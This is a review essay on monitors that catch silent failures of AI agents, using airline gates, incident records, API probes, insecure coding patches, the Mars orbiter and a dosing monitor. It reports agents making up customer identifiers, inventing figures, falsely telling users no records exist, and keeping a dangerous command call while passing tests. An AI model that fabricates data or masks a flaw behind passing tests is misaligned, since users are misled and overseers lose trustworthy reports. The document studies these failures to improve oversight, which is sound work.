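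Each team tested its own system, and Yu and colleagues work for a company, Corners. The two teams used different code and different agents, and both found gains on the same airline tasks, which gives the results some independent support. But Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested their gates on one set of tasks, and neither trial shows how well such rules work in a real airline.

Yu and colleagues also compared the gate with a language model that reads the conversation and approves or rejects each change. With this reviewer, the agent completed 47.2% of airline tasks, about the same as with the gate (47.6%), but the runs took 74% longer. With a locally run model as the reviewer, the agent completed 16.0% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32.0% with the gate.

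### Rules that depend on reading text

Some rules depend on facts that appear only in prose. If the airline also refunds passengers who are too ill to fly, for instance, a person or a program has to read the doctor's letter. RvLLM, one of Ferrando's examples of domain-aware monitoring, uses a language model to read the text and a logical rule to reach a verdict. It checks answers rather than tool calls.

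Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, illustrate it with a Singapore law against chewing gum on railway premises. An expert writes the rule as

InRailway(*x*) ⇒ not ChewGum(*x*)

and explains each condition in ordinary language. In a short story, Alex chews gum on a train, and it flies out and lands on a stranger's shirt. The language model marks both people as being on railway premises. It marks Alex as chewing gum and the stranger as "unknown". The logic then finds a breach by Alex and reaches no verdict on the stranger. If the model had misread who was chewing, the logic would have reached the wrong verdict without making any error of its own.

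RvLLM can also check a model with follow-up queries. If a model's output affirms that 15.2 is greater than 15.12, an algebra rule implies that 15.2 × 10 is greater than 15.12 × 10. RvLLM queries the model about the second comparison and reports an inconsistency if the answers conflict. This is a metamorphic test whose relation comes from the expert's rule.

In its makers' own trials, adding RvLLM raised the detection rate for violations of the railway law by between 15.7% and 50.2%, depending on the model. It caught nearly all the errors in 100 number comparisons and 52.2% of wrong solutions to inequalities, for which the experts' rules were incomplete. These detection rates don't measure how many correct answers an operator would have to recheck.

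### Completed tasks after a block

Dantas and colleagues also conclude in their review that blocking unsafe actions doesn't reliably lead agents to complete tasks safely. They report that a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely in most settings. They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from a single study.

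That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on an earlier version of the benchmark. The monitor was the same language model as the agent, prompted with safety rules. It could reject a proposed action up to three times before the system let the action through. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed, with the share completed without any violation in brackets.

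| Agent and tasks | No monitor | Monitor with safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Almost no tasks ended safely even without the monitor, so blocking didn't cause the low rates, but it didn't raise them much either. The main drawback was extra computation, as the agents with a monitor and a separate planning step used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

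The 94% interception rate is for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where the model made up a customer or order identifier in 93.7% of runs. In one run, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. Both percentages can be correct only if the interception rate excludes most of these made-up identifiers. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that reads only text has trouble telling where an identifier came from. They propose a program that rejects any identifier missing from earlier tool results but didn't test it.

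The study therefore provides little evidence about gates that check a database. Yu and colleagues' gate raised safe completion on airline tasks by 15 points with Gemma. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, safe completion rose from 18.4% to 46.8%.

The Llama result also shows why airline tasks may overstate how well a gate works. With the gate, Llama completed 117 of 250 runs but made only 28 database changes in total. At least 89 of the successful runs therefore changed nothing, because the right outcome was to leave the booking alone. A gate can complete such a task just by blocking the agent's actions. At a clinic where every patient needs a dose, blocking isn't enough, because the agent still has to find the right dose.

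A monitor can steer the agent towards a permitted action. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which applies the rules while the model is writing a tool call so that the call complies. In tests by Agent-C's developers, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

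## Evidence from deployed systems and from accidents

The trials of rule-enforcing monitors took place in simulated shops and airlines. Records from deployed systems can show that a kind of failure also happens outside such tests, as well as how long each case lasted and who found it. They can't show how common silent failures are, because a failure enters the record only after someone has noticed it.

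Suppose a clinic's staff notice 20 wrong doses from an agent in a year. If they notice half of all wrong doses, the agent made 40 errors, but if they notice one in twenty, it made 400. The incident log would look the same in both cases, so it can't establish the error rate on its own. A pharmacist could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of doses. A fall in reports is also hard to interpret, since the agent may have improved or the staff may have stopped looking.

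Published records have further gaps. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that organisations lack incentives to report incidents, and one complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

### Eight weeks in one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes the failures of a single system in unusual detail. Wu runs a personal assistant that connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs do tasks such as collecting and summarising notes and papers and sending Wu digests. The system has 4,286 unit tests, which test small pieces of code, and 827 other checks of its code and configuration. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. The table groups them by cause.

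| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The environment behaves in an unexpected way | 1 | A messaging app folded messages longer than about 4,000 characters |
| The code relies on a wrong assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| An error message disappears or loses its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the operator as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
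| A program, usually a language model, turns bad input into plausible false output | 4 | The assistant reported a crisis that never happened |
| Someone misses an operating step, or a diagnostic tool fails | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

The invented crisis began with one malformed character in a collected text:

1. The character broke a request to a language model, which failed with the error "HTTP 400".
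2. The script wrote its error messages to the same channel as its results, so the system stored the error text as if it were a summary.
3. A later step asked a model to find themes across the stored summaries. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", after the website where developers share AI models.
4. The system sent Wu the analysis as a routine digest.

A groundedness check might have flagged the crisis, because no source described one. Searching the stored summaries for error codes would have caught the fault a step earlier and requires no knowledge of the AI industry. Wu's main repair was one short change to the script that sent error messages to a separate channel.

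Unlike the withdrawn dosing table, many of these incidents produced an error signal that then got lost. The failed backups returned a permission error, and the component without its filter recorded the problem in a log that nobody read. Wu defines a failure as silent if its error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on, so the 22 incidents include both errors that generic monitoring can't detect and errors that better-connected generic monitoring would have caught.

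Wu reports that the failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the shortest case, the agent saved notes in a file reserved for control messages. This made the model answer every message with a fixed code word, which another component deleted before delivery, so users received nothing. A count of delivered messages would have exposed this quickly.

The backup failure may have gone unnoticed for less than 60 days, since Wu also calls it a 60-day investigation and describes weeks spent testing six wrong explanations. The operating system had blocked the backup program and was also blocking the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty results, which Wu's software recorded as normal. A monitor needs to distinguish a check that found nothing from one that was blocked.

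### Who noticed, and what they could notice

A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures, typically by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. Unit tests found almost none, but Wu points out that this is because the record covers silent incidents, and a fault that a test caught never became one. Wu also acknowledges that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

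Wu found failures mainly by reading, which catches some errors more easily than others. Any reader can see that a message is missing, but only a reader who knows the right dose can see that 225 mg is wrong. None of the incidents that Wu describes in detail involves a wrong unit or a withdrawn source, but this is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because reading would probably have missed them.

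Most of the checks that would have caught Wu's incidents require knowledge of the system rather than of a field. One new job never ran, and so left no log, because nobody had added it to the schedule. Wu later wrote a program that compares the list of registered jobs with the schedule. An operator already has this kind of knowledge or can easily write it down, as with the parameter lists that Dip and colleagues used.

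Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place at the time could have prevented them. The checks could not have fully prevented any of them, which is almost inevitable because an incident they had prevented wouldn't be on the list. They would have given a partial warning of two. For 12 of the 15, nobody had thought of checking for that type of problem, which does show where the gaps were. Wu judged that the checks added after each incident would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

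A check can fail silently. Wu tests new checks by deliberately breaking the system to see whether they raise an alarm. One such test raised no alarm, which led Wu to discover 67 older checks that had been running empty code for months and passing every time. An operator who only counted passed checks would have mistaken those passes for evidence that the system was working.

Wu also has a language model criticise the previous day's output. The model found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also wrongly reported that a text had been shortened, because it had seen only a sample. Wu gives no miss or false-alarm rates for the model.

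All this evidence comes from one system with one operator over eight weeks. A failure that began in the last week could enter the record only if someone found and explained it within days, so the record underrepresents failures that go unnoticed for a long time. Wu and Claude, Anthropic's model, classified the incidents together without independent reviewers, and Claude drafted the paper.

### Live services that accept a wrong query

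Wu's record shows failures inside one operator's software, but an agent also depends on outside services that the operator can't inspect. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested live commercial services from 27 vendors by sending them slightly wrong requests. The experiment did not record what happened to users.

One service searches for people by job level and company size. It abbreviates "vice president" to "vp" and writes the range from 51 to 200 employees as "51,200". All four requests in the table returned a success code.

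| Job level | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | Left out | 160,884 |

In the second request, the service returned nothing because it didn't recognise the job level, which made it look as if no vice presidents worked at companies of that size. In the third, it ignored the company size because a hyphen had replaced the comma. A monitor can detect the ignored filter by repeating the request without it and comparing the counts. These silent failures fit Dip and colleagues' finding that 11 of 15 research APIs failed silently in at least one way.

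Li and colleagues then looked for what predicts such failures by comparing rules that a service states in its schema, where a validator can apply them, with rules that it states only in a written description. They excluded altered requests that the service still understood correctly. All 111 requests that broke a schema rule produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a written rule failed silently.

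The comparison is weaker evidence about the vendors than it seems, because the researchers reached all the services through one intermediary, Monid, whose validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request got to a vendor. The result does show that a generic validator can stop these errors once someone has put the rule in the schema. In 2,501 public API descriptions, only 15.2% of parameters had any rule that a validator could apply. Some of the other parameters, such as a person's name, may not need one, but 40.1% of the descriptions contained at least one written rule that was missing from the schema.

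### What agents did with the empty results

The researchers gave 12 models ordinary search tasks on some of these services. One service describes its department field with a single example, "executive", although it accepts at least 17 terms. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term the service didn't accept. When the researchers listed the accepted terms in the schema, none of 89 attempts failed. With a full list in the written description, only 9 of 178 attempts on two other fields failed silently.

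They also let the agents finish their tasks and answer the user. In 94 runs, the last search returned nothing. The agent tried a different value in 11 of these and never found the right one, because it could only guess at synonyms. In 41% of the runs, the agent told the user that no such records existed. In 12%, it made up a figure, such as "5 to 7 million engineers". A groundedness check could catch the invented figures, but it would accept the false statement that there were no records, because the tool returned zero.

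These percentages don't show how often agents fail in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose fields with incomplete descriptions and the agent tests covered only three vendors. The researchers are affiliated with the company that runs Monid, although they based their count of schema rules partly on public documents to make it independent of that company.

One car-search service describes its condition field as "used or new", but the field also accepts "cpo" for certified pre-owned cars, which a manufacturer or dealer has inspected. When a task asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models entered "used" in all 23 attempts and received 21 plausible cars. Comparing counts could not detect this error, because the request was valid and the filter worked. Catching it requires comparing the search with the user's words and knowing that most used cars aren't certified. A general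 model probably has that knowledge, but it can't suggest "cpo" unless someone has documented the term. Adding the term to the schema removed the error.

### Patches that pass their tests

Software security is an example of a field that has already written down much of its knowledge. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents wrote or repaired Python programs. The researchers produced these runs themselves, using tasks from two test datasets and the older model GPT-4o-mini, so the runs aren't records of deployed agents either.

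In one task, an agent had to repair a program that built a command from user input, which could let an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The program passed its tests because they used only harmless input.

The researchers ran each working patch through Bandit, a public scanner for security problems in Python code, and through a scoring rule for risky combinations, such as user input reaching a command. These checks flagged 252 runs. A manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures and rejected the other 82, so about a third of the alarms were false. A second reviewer reached the same verdict on 28 of 35 cases.

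The 170 failures are 16.5% of the runs, but that isn't an estimate of how often coding agents leave security holes, because all the tasks concerned security and the researchers chose many of them to study particular patterns. They also reviewed only flagged runs, so nobody knows how many flaws the checks missed.

The scanner is a domain-aware monitor because it applies rules about which program calls are dangerous. But it doesn't need to know what a program is for, so the same rules work for a bank and a hospital. Ore and colleagues' unit checks for shared robot libraries were similarly reusable. A clinic's dosing table is not as widely useful, so the clinic has to pay for its own rules.

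General review by language models seems to have added little protection. In 87 of the 115 failures in multi-agent systems, a reviewer agent had examined the work and let the flaw through. But as with Wu's unit tests, these figures leave out the successes. If a reviewer found a flaw and another agent fixed it, the run was not counted among the 170 failures, so the study can't show what share of flaws reviewers catch.

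The agents also tended to make the same mistakes. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven agent systems left the same type of weakness, and these cases made up 107 of the 170 failures. All seven used the same model and similar prompts. An operator who compared two such systems could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### What practitioners say they lack

Programmers can use Bandit as a reference for at least some kinds of error. Many operators have no comparable reference, according to Rao and colleagues. They held three workshops in 2025 with staff from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers.

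Participants reported a lack of high-quality ground truth, meaning outputs that someone has reliably labeled as right or wrong. According to one paper in the review, these labels are often late, expensive or unavailable once a system is in use. Detectors like Advani's need them, but an airline may learn of a wrong refund only when a customer or an auditor complains.

Missing labels also make it hard to detect drift, which is a change over time in a system's data or performance. One participant asked how to tell when a model becomes stale. Without labels, an operator can still measure changes in the inputs. If a clinic starts treating children, for example, the average recorded weight will fall. But that drop doesn't show whether the agent's doses are still correct. The doses could also become wrong while weights stay steady, if the clinic replaces its dosing table.

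Participants also said that qualified people are hard to hire and train, and one warned that an organisation with too few AI experts could have blind spots and be overconfident in its monitoring. They were describing a shortage of people who understand AI systems. A clinic would also need a pharmacist's time, because an engineer who knows how to build a monitor wouldn't know the correct dose.

Rao and colleagues report opinions and published findings but don't measure how many operators have these problems. Their account helps explain why so many field records depend on a person happening to notice something.

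### The Mars Climate Orbiter

Accident investigations cover only failures with obvious consequences, but investigators can reconstruct which signals existed beforehand and why nobody acted on them. The loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 involved no AI agent, but the error was that one program passed data to another in the wrong unit.

NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) attributes the mishap to a units error in a program on the ground. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and sometimes fired small thrusters to remove the momentum that built up in them. Each firing also changed the spacecraft's path slightly. The program calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The specification required newton-seconds, but the program used pound-seconds.

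One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so if a firing delivered 44.5 newton-seconds, the program wrote 10, and the navigation software read this as 10 newton-seconds. The navigation software therefore underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. The firings also happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, so the small errors added up over the nine-month flight.

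Checking the files' format didn't catch the wrong unit. For the first four months, the navigators couldn't use the files because of format errors and faulty data on the spacecraft's orientation. Engineers corrected these problems by April 1999, but the files still contained impulses in the wrong unit. The specification gave the correct unit, but the program's developers hadn't followed it.

The navigators had warning signs. Within about a week of starting to use the files, they could see that the data underestimated the thrusters' effect. They later calculated the path in three ways. The method that used only Doppler data, which show how fast the spacecraft is moving towards or away from Earth, consistently placed it closer to Mars than the other two did. The board writes that these discrepancies "were not resolved".

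The last course correction aimed for a closest approach of 226 km, but the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km during the following week, and to as low as 110 km about an hour before arrival. The spacecraft could survive at 80 km or more. After the loss, investigators calculated that it had come within 57 km of the surface.

The evidence was weak because Doppler data show motion only along the line between Earth and the spacecraft, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The navigators also weren't familiar with the spacecraft's design and handled conflicts in the data by email instead of filing formal problem reports. A generic alarm for disagreement between the three methods would have added little to what they already knew. They lacked an explanation for the disagreement and a rule for what to do until they had one.

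The spacecraft's own computer provided a better reference. It calculated the velocity changes in the correct units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators learned of this only long after launch. According to NASA, an early comparison of these data with the tracking data "might have uncovered the units problem". The spacecraft's figures and the ground program's should also have differed by a factor of about 4.45 for each firing, which an engineer could recognise as the conversion from pounds to newtons.

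An end-to-end test before launch could also have found the error, if someone had run a thruster firing of known strength through the ground program and checked the result in newton-seconds. The board found no sign that anyone had completed such a test. NASA (2009) likewise concluded in a later safety message that verification hadn't confirmed that the navigation software met its requirements. Both checks require a correct value from outside the faulty program, but no knowledge beyond basic physics and the interface specification.

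### A token priced at $1.12

The spacecraft's error built up over months, whereas a wrong price at the lending service Moonwell on 15 February 2026 did most of its damage before anyone could correct it. Moonwell's users borrow against cryptocurrency that they deposit as security. If the deposit loses too much value, others can repay part of the loan and take some of the deposit.

Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026) reports that the error affected cbETH, a token that represents holdings of the cryptocurrency ether. The price in dollars takes two steps:

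(ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether) = dollars per cbETH

One cbETH was worth about $2,200, which is its rate of 1.12 ether multiplied by an ether price of about $1,960. The new configuration left out the ether price, so Moonwell valued each token at $1.12. Automated traders repaid small debts and took large deposits in return, leaving Moonwell with about $1.78 million in bad debt (loans that the remaining collateral didn't cover).

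Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to a code change that listed Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author alongside a Moonwell developer. But Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed the model later softened this view and said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake. The case is therefore a useful example of an error that a monitor should catch whoever wrote the code, but poor evidence that AI models write worse code than people.

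A schema that only required a positive number would have accepted 1.12. The formula produced ether per cbETH where Moonwell needed dollars per cbETH, so a unit checker could have rejected it before release if someone had declared its units. Such a check is ordinary dimensional analysis, with currencies in place of metres and seconds.

Unlike the orbiter's error, this one was also obvious from the value. The price was too low by a factor of almost 2,000, so a simple limit on price changes would have caught it without any knowledge of the market. But the check had to run before the new price took effect and be able to block it. If an alarm had called an engineer afterwards, automated traders could have acted on the price before the engineer corrected it.

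Moonwell could have avoided that race by comparing the new price source with the old one, or with an independent market price, before switching. Two sources for the same token should nearly agree even during a crash, because a real fall in its value affects both. Blocking the switch if they differed by more than, say, 5% would have stopped this error and raised fewer false alarms than a fixed limit on price movements. Moonwell already had reason to add such a check after another mispriced asset left it with almost $3.7 million in bad debt in November 2025.

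## What verified domain knowledge a monitor would need

The orbiter's navigators and Moonwell's engineers both needed a correct value from outside the faulty program, in a form they could compare with its output. A clinic's dosing monitor needs more than a list of doses to make such comparisons. The table shows what the clinic has to store and which error each item exposes.

| Part of the store | Dosing example | Error it exposes |
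|---|---|---|
| Quantities with coded units | A weight of 150, with the code for pounds | Pounds read as kilograms |
| Reference values with a source, a version and a validity interval | 1.0 mg per kg, from version 4 of the pharmacy's table, in force since 1 June | A dose from the withdrawn table |
| The date of each entry | Recorded on 4 June | Past doses that relied on a late or mistaken entry |
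| Relations between fields | Dose = rate × weight | Wrong arithmetic or a missing conversion |
| Provenance, a link from each number to its origin | The weight comes from this patient's latest record | An invented weight |

### Units that a program can compare

Hand-typed abbreviations are a poor basis for a check because one abbreviation can stand for several units. *The Unified Code for Units of Measure* (Schadow and McDonald, 2024) lists examples from older standards, where "a" meant both a year and an are (100 square metres) and "cd" could mean a candela or a hundredth of a day. One standard could not specify which of three American systems of mass a unit belonged to. The apothecaries' ounce is 31.1 g and the ordinary ounce is 28.35 g, a 10% difference that a monitor could rarely detect from the values alone.

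Schadow and McDonald's code system, UCUM, gives each unit one meaning. It defines a unit by a numeric factor and the exponents of its base units, which is almost the same information the drone checker SA4U tracks. A program can use these definitions to convert pounds to kilograms or to recognize that two differently written units are equal.

UCUM doesn't record what a value measures. People can add a note in curly braces, but a fully conforming program must discard it. This could matter for drugs that come as a salt, which weighs more than the active ingredient it contains. If a clinic wrote "mg{salt}" for one dose and "mg{base}" for another, a monitor that compared the codes would treat the units as identical.

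QUDT, a catalogue of units that OPC Foundation's *QUDT syntax reference* traces to a NASA project, also records the kind of quantity. Torque has its own entry and list of applicable units, so a monitor can reject a torque used as an energy. QUDT includes the UCUM codes, so an operator can use both systems. The clinic would still have to define kinds of quantity specific to its work, such as the salt and the active ingredient.

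### When a rule held and when the clinic recorded it

A monitor can use a validity interval to look up which dose was right on a given day. The interval doesn't show what the store contained that day, which may be different if someone updated the store late. A bi-temporal record therefore has a second pair of dates. The first pair records valid time, the period when a fact holds in the world, and the second records transaction time, the period when the database contained that version of the fact. According to Yadav, database researchers formalised the distinction in 1985, and the SQL standard has included it since 2011.

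Suppose the clinic cuts the dose from 1.5 to 1.0 mg per kg on 1 June, but the pharmacist doesn't enter the change until 4 June. The store then contains three rows.

| Dose | Holds from | Holds until | Entered | Row replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mg per kg | 1 January | No end date | 1 January | 4 June |
| 1.5 mg per kg | 1 January | 1 June | 4 June | – |
| 1.0 mg per kg | 1 June | No end date | 4 June | – |

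An auditor who later looks up the dose for 2 June will find 1.0 mg per kg in the current rows. The first row shows that the store contained 1.5 mg per kg on that date. The monitor therefore passed wrong doses on 1, 2 and 3 June because its store was out of date, and the clinic can list the patients who received them.

A typing error needs a different repair. If the right dose had been 1.0 since 1 January but somebody had entered 1.5, the pharmacist would replace the row with one that gives 1.0 from that date, and the clinic would have to contact everyone treated since then. *TGMS* (Zhang, 2026) gives a database separate commands for the two cases. "Retract" ends a fact's valid time because the world changed, and "correct" replaces a record that was wrong from the start but keeps the old version for auditors.

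Software can confuse the two. *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction for business relationships. It describes a memory system called Zep that lets a language model compare new facts with old ones. According to the survey, when two facts conflict, Zep records the old one as ending when the new one takes effect. Applied to the typing error, that rule would leave 1.5 mg per kg on record as correct for the months before.

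Zhang tested the database on logs of who messaged whom, with some questions about what the records had contained before a correction. With a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, the system answered 89.7% of these correction questions correctly, while two systems that kept only the latest data answered none correctly. Those two systems didn't have the old records, so the result shows the value of keeping them but doesn't measure how well each system reasons.

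### Links from each number to its origin

A language model can misstate a figure even when it has been given the correct one. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes that software check each number just before a user sees it. The data provider supplies claims, each with an identifier, a subject, a date, a value, a unit and details such as the version of the dataset. The model must attach a claim's identifier to every number it takes from the data. The software then compares the number with the claim and marks the number as verified only if they match.

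A policy determines what counts as a match. In Solatorio's example, the official growth rate of the Philippine economy in 2024 is 5.7%. If the policy allows rounding to a whole number, "6%" counts as a match. For drug doses, Solatorio suggests requiring exact equality.

Solatorio proves that a number can get the mark only if it matches a supplied claim, but says this doesn't show the data are true. If the provider still supplied the withdrawn table, 1.5 mg per kg would get the mark. The dose itself may also match no single claim, because it is the product of two numbers. The monitor must therefore check where both inputs came from and then repeat the multiplication.

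Zhang's system also checks each claim in an answer against the query results it cites. With this check, none of 268 answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with 21 of 270 (7.8%) without it. But only 54.8% of the answers that contained a checkable claim were correct, since a number can match the result of a query that doesn't answer the user's question.

Zhang then planted errors in correct answers. The checker caught all 100 cases in which microseconds were changed to milliseconds and all 60 in which a value came from the wrong version of the records, with no false alarms on the unaltered answers. It caught none of the 100 answers that left an item out of a list, because every remaining item had support. A summary that named four of a patient's five allergies would pass the check for the same reason.

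A link also has to show whether the evidence is complete. In one run, a query matched 343 rows but returned only the first page of 100, and the model counted those 100 correctly. Zhang's system now labels partial results and everything calculated from them. The checker accepted all 15 counts based on partial pages when the labels were missing, but rated none of them as fully supported when the labels were present.

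### The dosing monitor

These parts are enough to build a monitor for the clinic. The agent must submit its dose with the identifiers of the weight record and the dosing rule it used. The monitor takes the patient, the drug and the time from the clinic's order, because an agent that looked up the wrong patient would also report the wrong patient.

```
check(answer, patient, drug, time):

  1  w = records.find(answer.weight_id)
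     if w is missing, or w.value is empty, or w.patient ≠ patient:
         return BLOCK "no recorded weight for this patient"

  2  if w.unit is missing:
         return UNKNOWN "weigh the patient again"

3  rule = store.rule(drug, valid_at = time)
     if there is no rule:
         return UNKNOWN "no verified rule for this drug"
     if answer.rule_id ≠ rule.id:
         return BLOCK "the agent used a rule that is not in force"

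4  kg = convert(w.value, from = w.unit, to = "kg")
     last = records.previous_weight_in_kg(patient)
     if last exists and kg differs from last by more than 15%:
         return UNKNOWN "weigh the patient again"

  5  right_dose = rule.mg_per_kg × kg
     if answer.dose_in_mg differs from right_dose by more than 0.5:
         return BLOCK "the dose should be", right_dose

     return PASS
```

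The table shows the monitor's results on the original three errors, a variant of the unit error, and a new error in which a nurse types 86.0 kg for a new patient who weighs 68.0 kg. The dosing rule is 1.5 mg per kg in the cases where the agent reports 225 or 105 mg, and 1.0 mg per kg in the other two.

| Case | Agent's dose | Right dose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of "150" with no unit | 225 mg | 102 mg | Unknown at step 2 |
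| Weight of "150 lb", which the agent reads as kilograms | 225 mg | 102 mg | Blocked at step 5 |
| Withdrawn table | 102 mg | 68 mg | Blocked at step 3 |
| Invented weight of 70 kg | 105 mg | Unknown without a weight | Blocked at step 1 |
| 68.0 kg typed as 86.0 kg | 86 mg | 68 mg | Passes |

The mistyped weight passes because a patient who weighed 86 kg would have the same record, rule and dose. If the patient had been to the clinic before, step 4 would catch this error, since 86 is 26% more than 68. Step 4 would still miss a weight typed as 63.0, which is only 7% too low.

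This monitor needs little medical knowledge. Steps 1 and 2 need access to the records, and step 5 needs a conversion table and one multiplication. A pharmacist has to supply the rule in step 3, and someone who knows how patients' weights change has to choose the limit in step 4. The rule must also reach the store by a different route from the agent's search results, or the monitor and the agent could both rely on the withdrawn table.

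### RADAR

Researchers don't seem to have published a trial of a complete monitor of this kind, but they have tried parts of it in several systems. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, built RADAR, which checks the steps of agents that analyse data files. They began with DS-STAR, an existing agent that reviews its own work. In 405 of 580 DS-STAR runs that scored zero, the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure. In one of these, it had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without specifying which rows belonged together, so each row was paired with every row of the other ranking, producing a tidy table of 25 rows.

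RADAR works in three stages:

1. Before the analysis, it records what each file contains, where in the file each item is, and whether it has inspected all of the file or only part.
2. The agent then works through eight types of operation, such as loading a table or running a query, and must name the inputs of each one.
3. Before a query runs, the software compares it with the recorded contents. It can reject the query and return the reason, so that the agent can revise it.

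One of RADAR's checks is whether the value in a filter exists in the column. If an agent selects rows where the country is "United States" but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", the query would return nothing. RADAR rejects the query only if it has a complete list of the column's values, because a value missing from a partial preview might still appear further down the file. It tests whether the list is complete by comparing its length with the number of distinct values in the column.

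The researchers tested RADAR on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, and then removed one part at a time.

| System | Silent errors | KramaBench score | DA-Code score | DABStep score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-STAR | 405 | 48.4% | 46.4% | 32.9% |
| RADAR without the record of file contents | 409 | 61.6% | 48.9% | 44.2% |
| RADAR without checks, feedback or repair | 377 | 64.6% | 50.6% | 42.2% |
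| RADAR | 289 | 72.3% | 52.9% | 52.4% |

Removing the record of file contents added 120 silent errors, and removing the checks, along with the feedback and automatic repairs, added 88. This fits Dip and colleagues' finding that a judge needs evidence for its verdicts to be useful. Even with the extra work, running all 104 KramaBench tasks cost $1.16 with RADAR, compared with $3.47 with DS-STAR.

With RADAR, the share of delivered results with a wrong transformation, such as the faulty join, fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but the share based on the wrong data or scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect a bad join from the sizes of the tables. To detect a wrong selection, it would need to know what the question means in that field, which Yan and colleagues deliberately leave to the language model.

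### NIST's evaluation probes

NIST has taken a different approach and given language models a library that people have chosen. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes an agent that writes research reports from a fixed set of trusted documents. After the agent finishes a section, three LLM judges, which NIST calls probes, rate every citation against the passage it cites:

- Faithfulness: does the passage support the claim?
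- Completeness: does the claim reflect the whole message of the passage, including its doubts? If the source has "suggests", the report shouldn't have "proves".
- Sufficiency: is the passage strong enough evidence for the claim, or has the agent turned a local finding into a general one?

The software stores each verdict with its reasons, so a reader can trace a claim to its source. In a demonstration from NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, the open model gpt-oss-120b used an introductory textbook to write a report on computing. In this material, NIST gives no error rates for the probes and lists measuring their effect on accuracy as future work.

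At the clinic, a probe could flag the 102 mg dose only if someone had removed the withdrawn table from the library, so that no document supported 1.5 mg per kg. In this arrangement, people vouch for the choice of documents and a language model does the checking.

The four systems differ most in who stands behind the reference.

| System | What it compares | Who vouches for the reference |
|---|---|---|
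| Yan and colleagues' RADAR | An agent's operations with the contents of its files | Nobody |
| Zhang's database | Claims with the results of queries | Nobody, though Zhang tested the software that runs the queries |
| Solatorio's protocol | Displayed numbers with supplied figures | The organisation that supplies the data |
| NIST's probes | Claims with the passages they cite | The people who chose the documents |

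### What "verified" can mean

The sample report in *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (2026) has the status "VALIDATED", although one of its lines shows that the program had not passed a trial run. The label meant only that the program's syntax and data format were correct.

An entry such as "1.0 mg per kg" could be labeled "verified" in at least four ways. Most obviously, a pharmacist could compare it with the clinic's official notice and sign it. The signature shows that one person found no mistake on one day. A hurried reviewer may approve almost anything that looks reasonable, much as people accepted many of Daikon's incorrect rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) acknowledges that it tested its checker's usefulness in a few timed trials with one expert and didn't assess automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output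 uncritically.

The clinic could instead look for a second source, such as the manufacturer's leaflet. Agreement between the two sources means little if one copied the other or if both predate the change. Language models can also share a mistake. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a study of molecule design in which every model tested underestimated the same quantity, so no way of weighting their predictions could remove the error.

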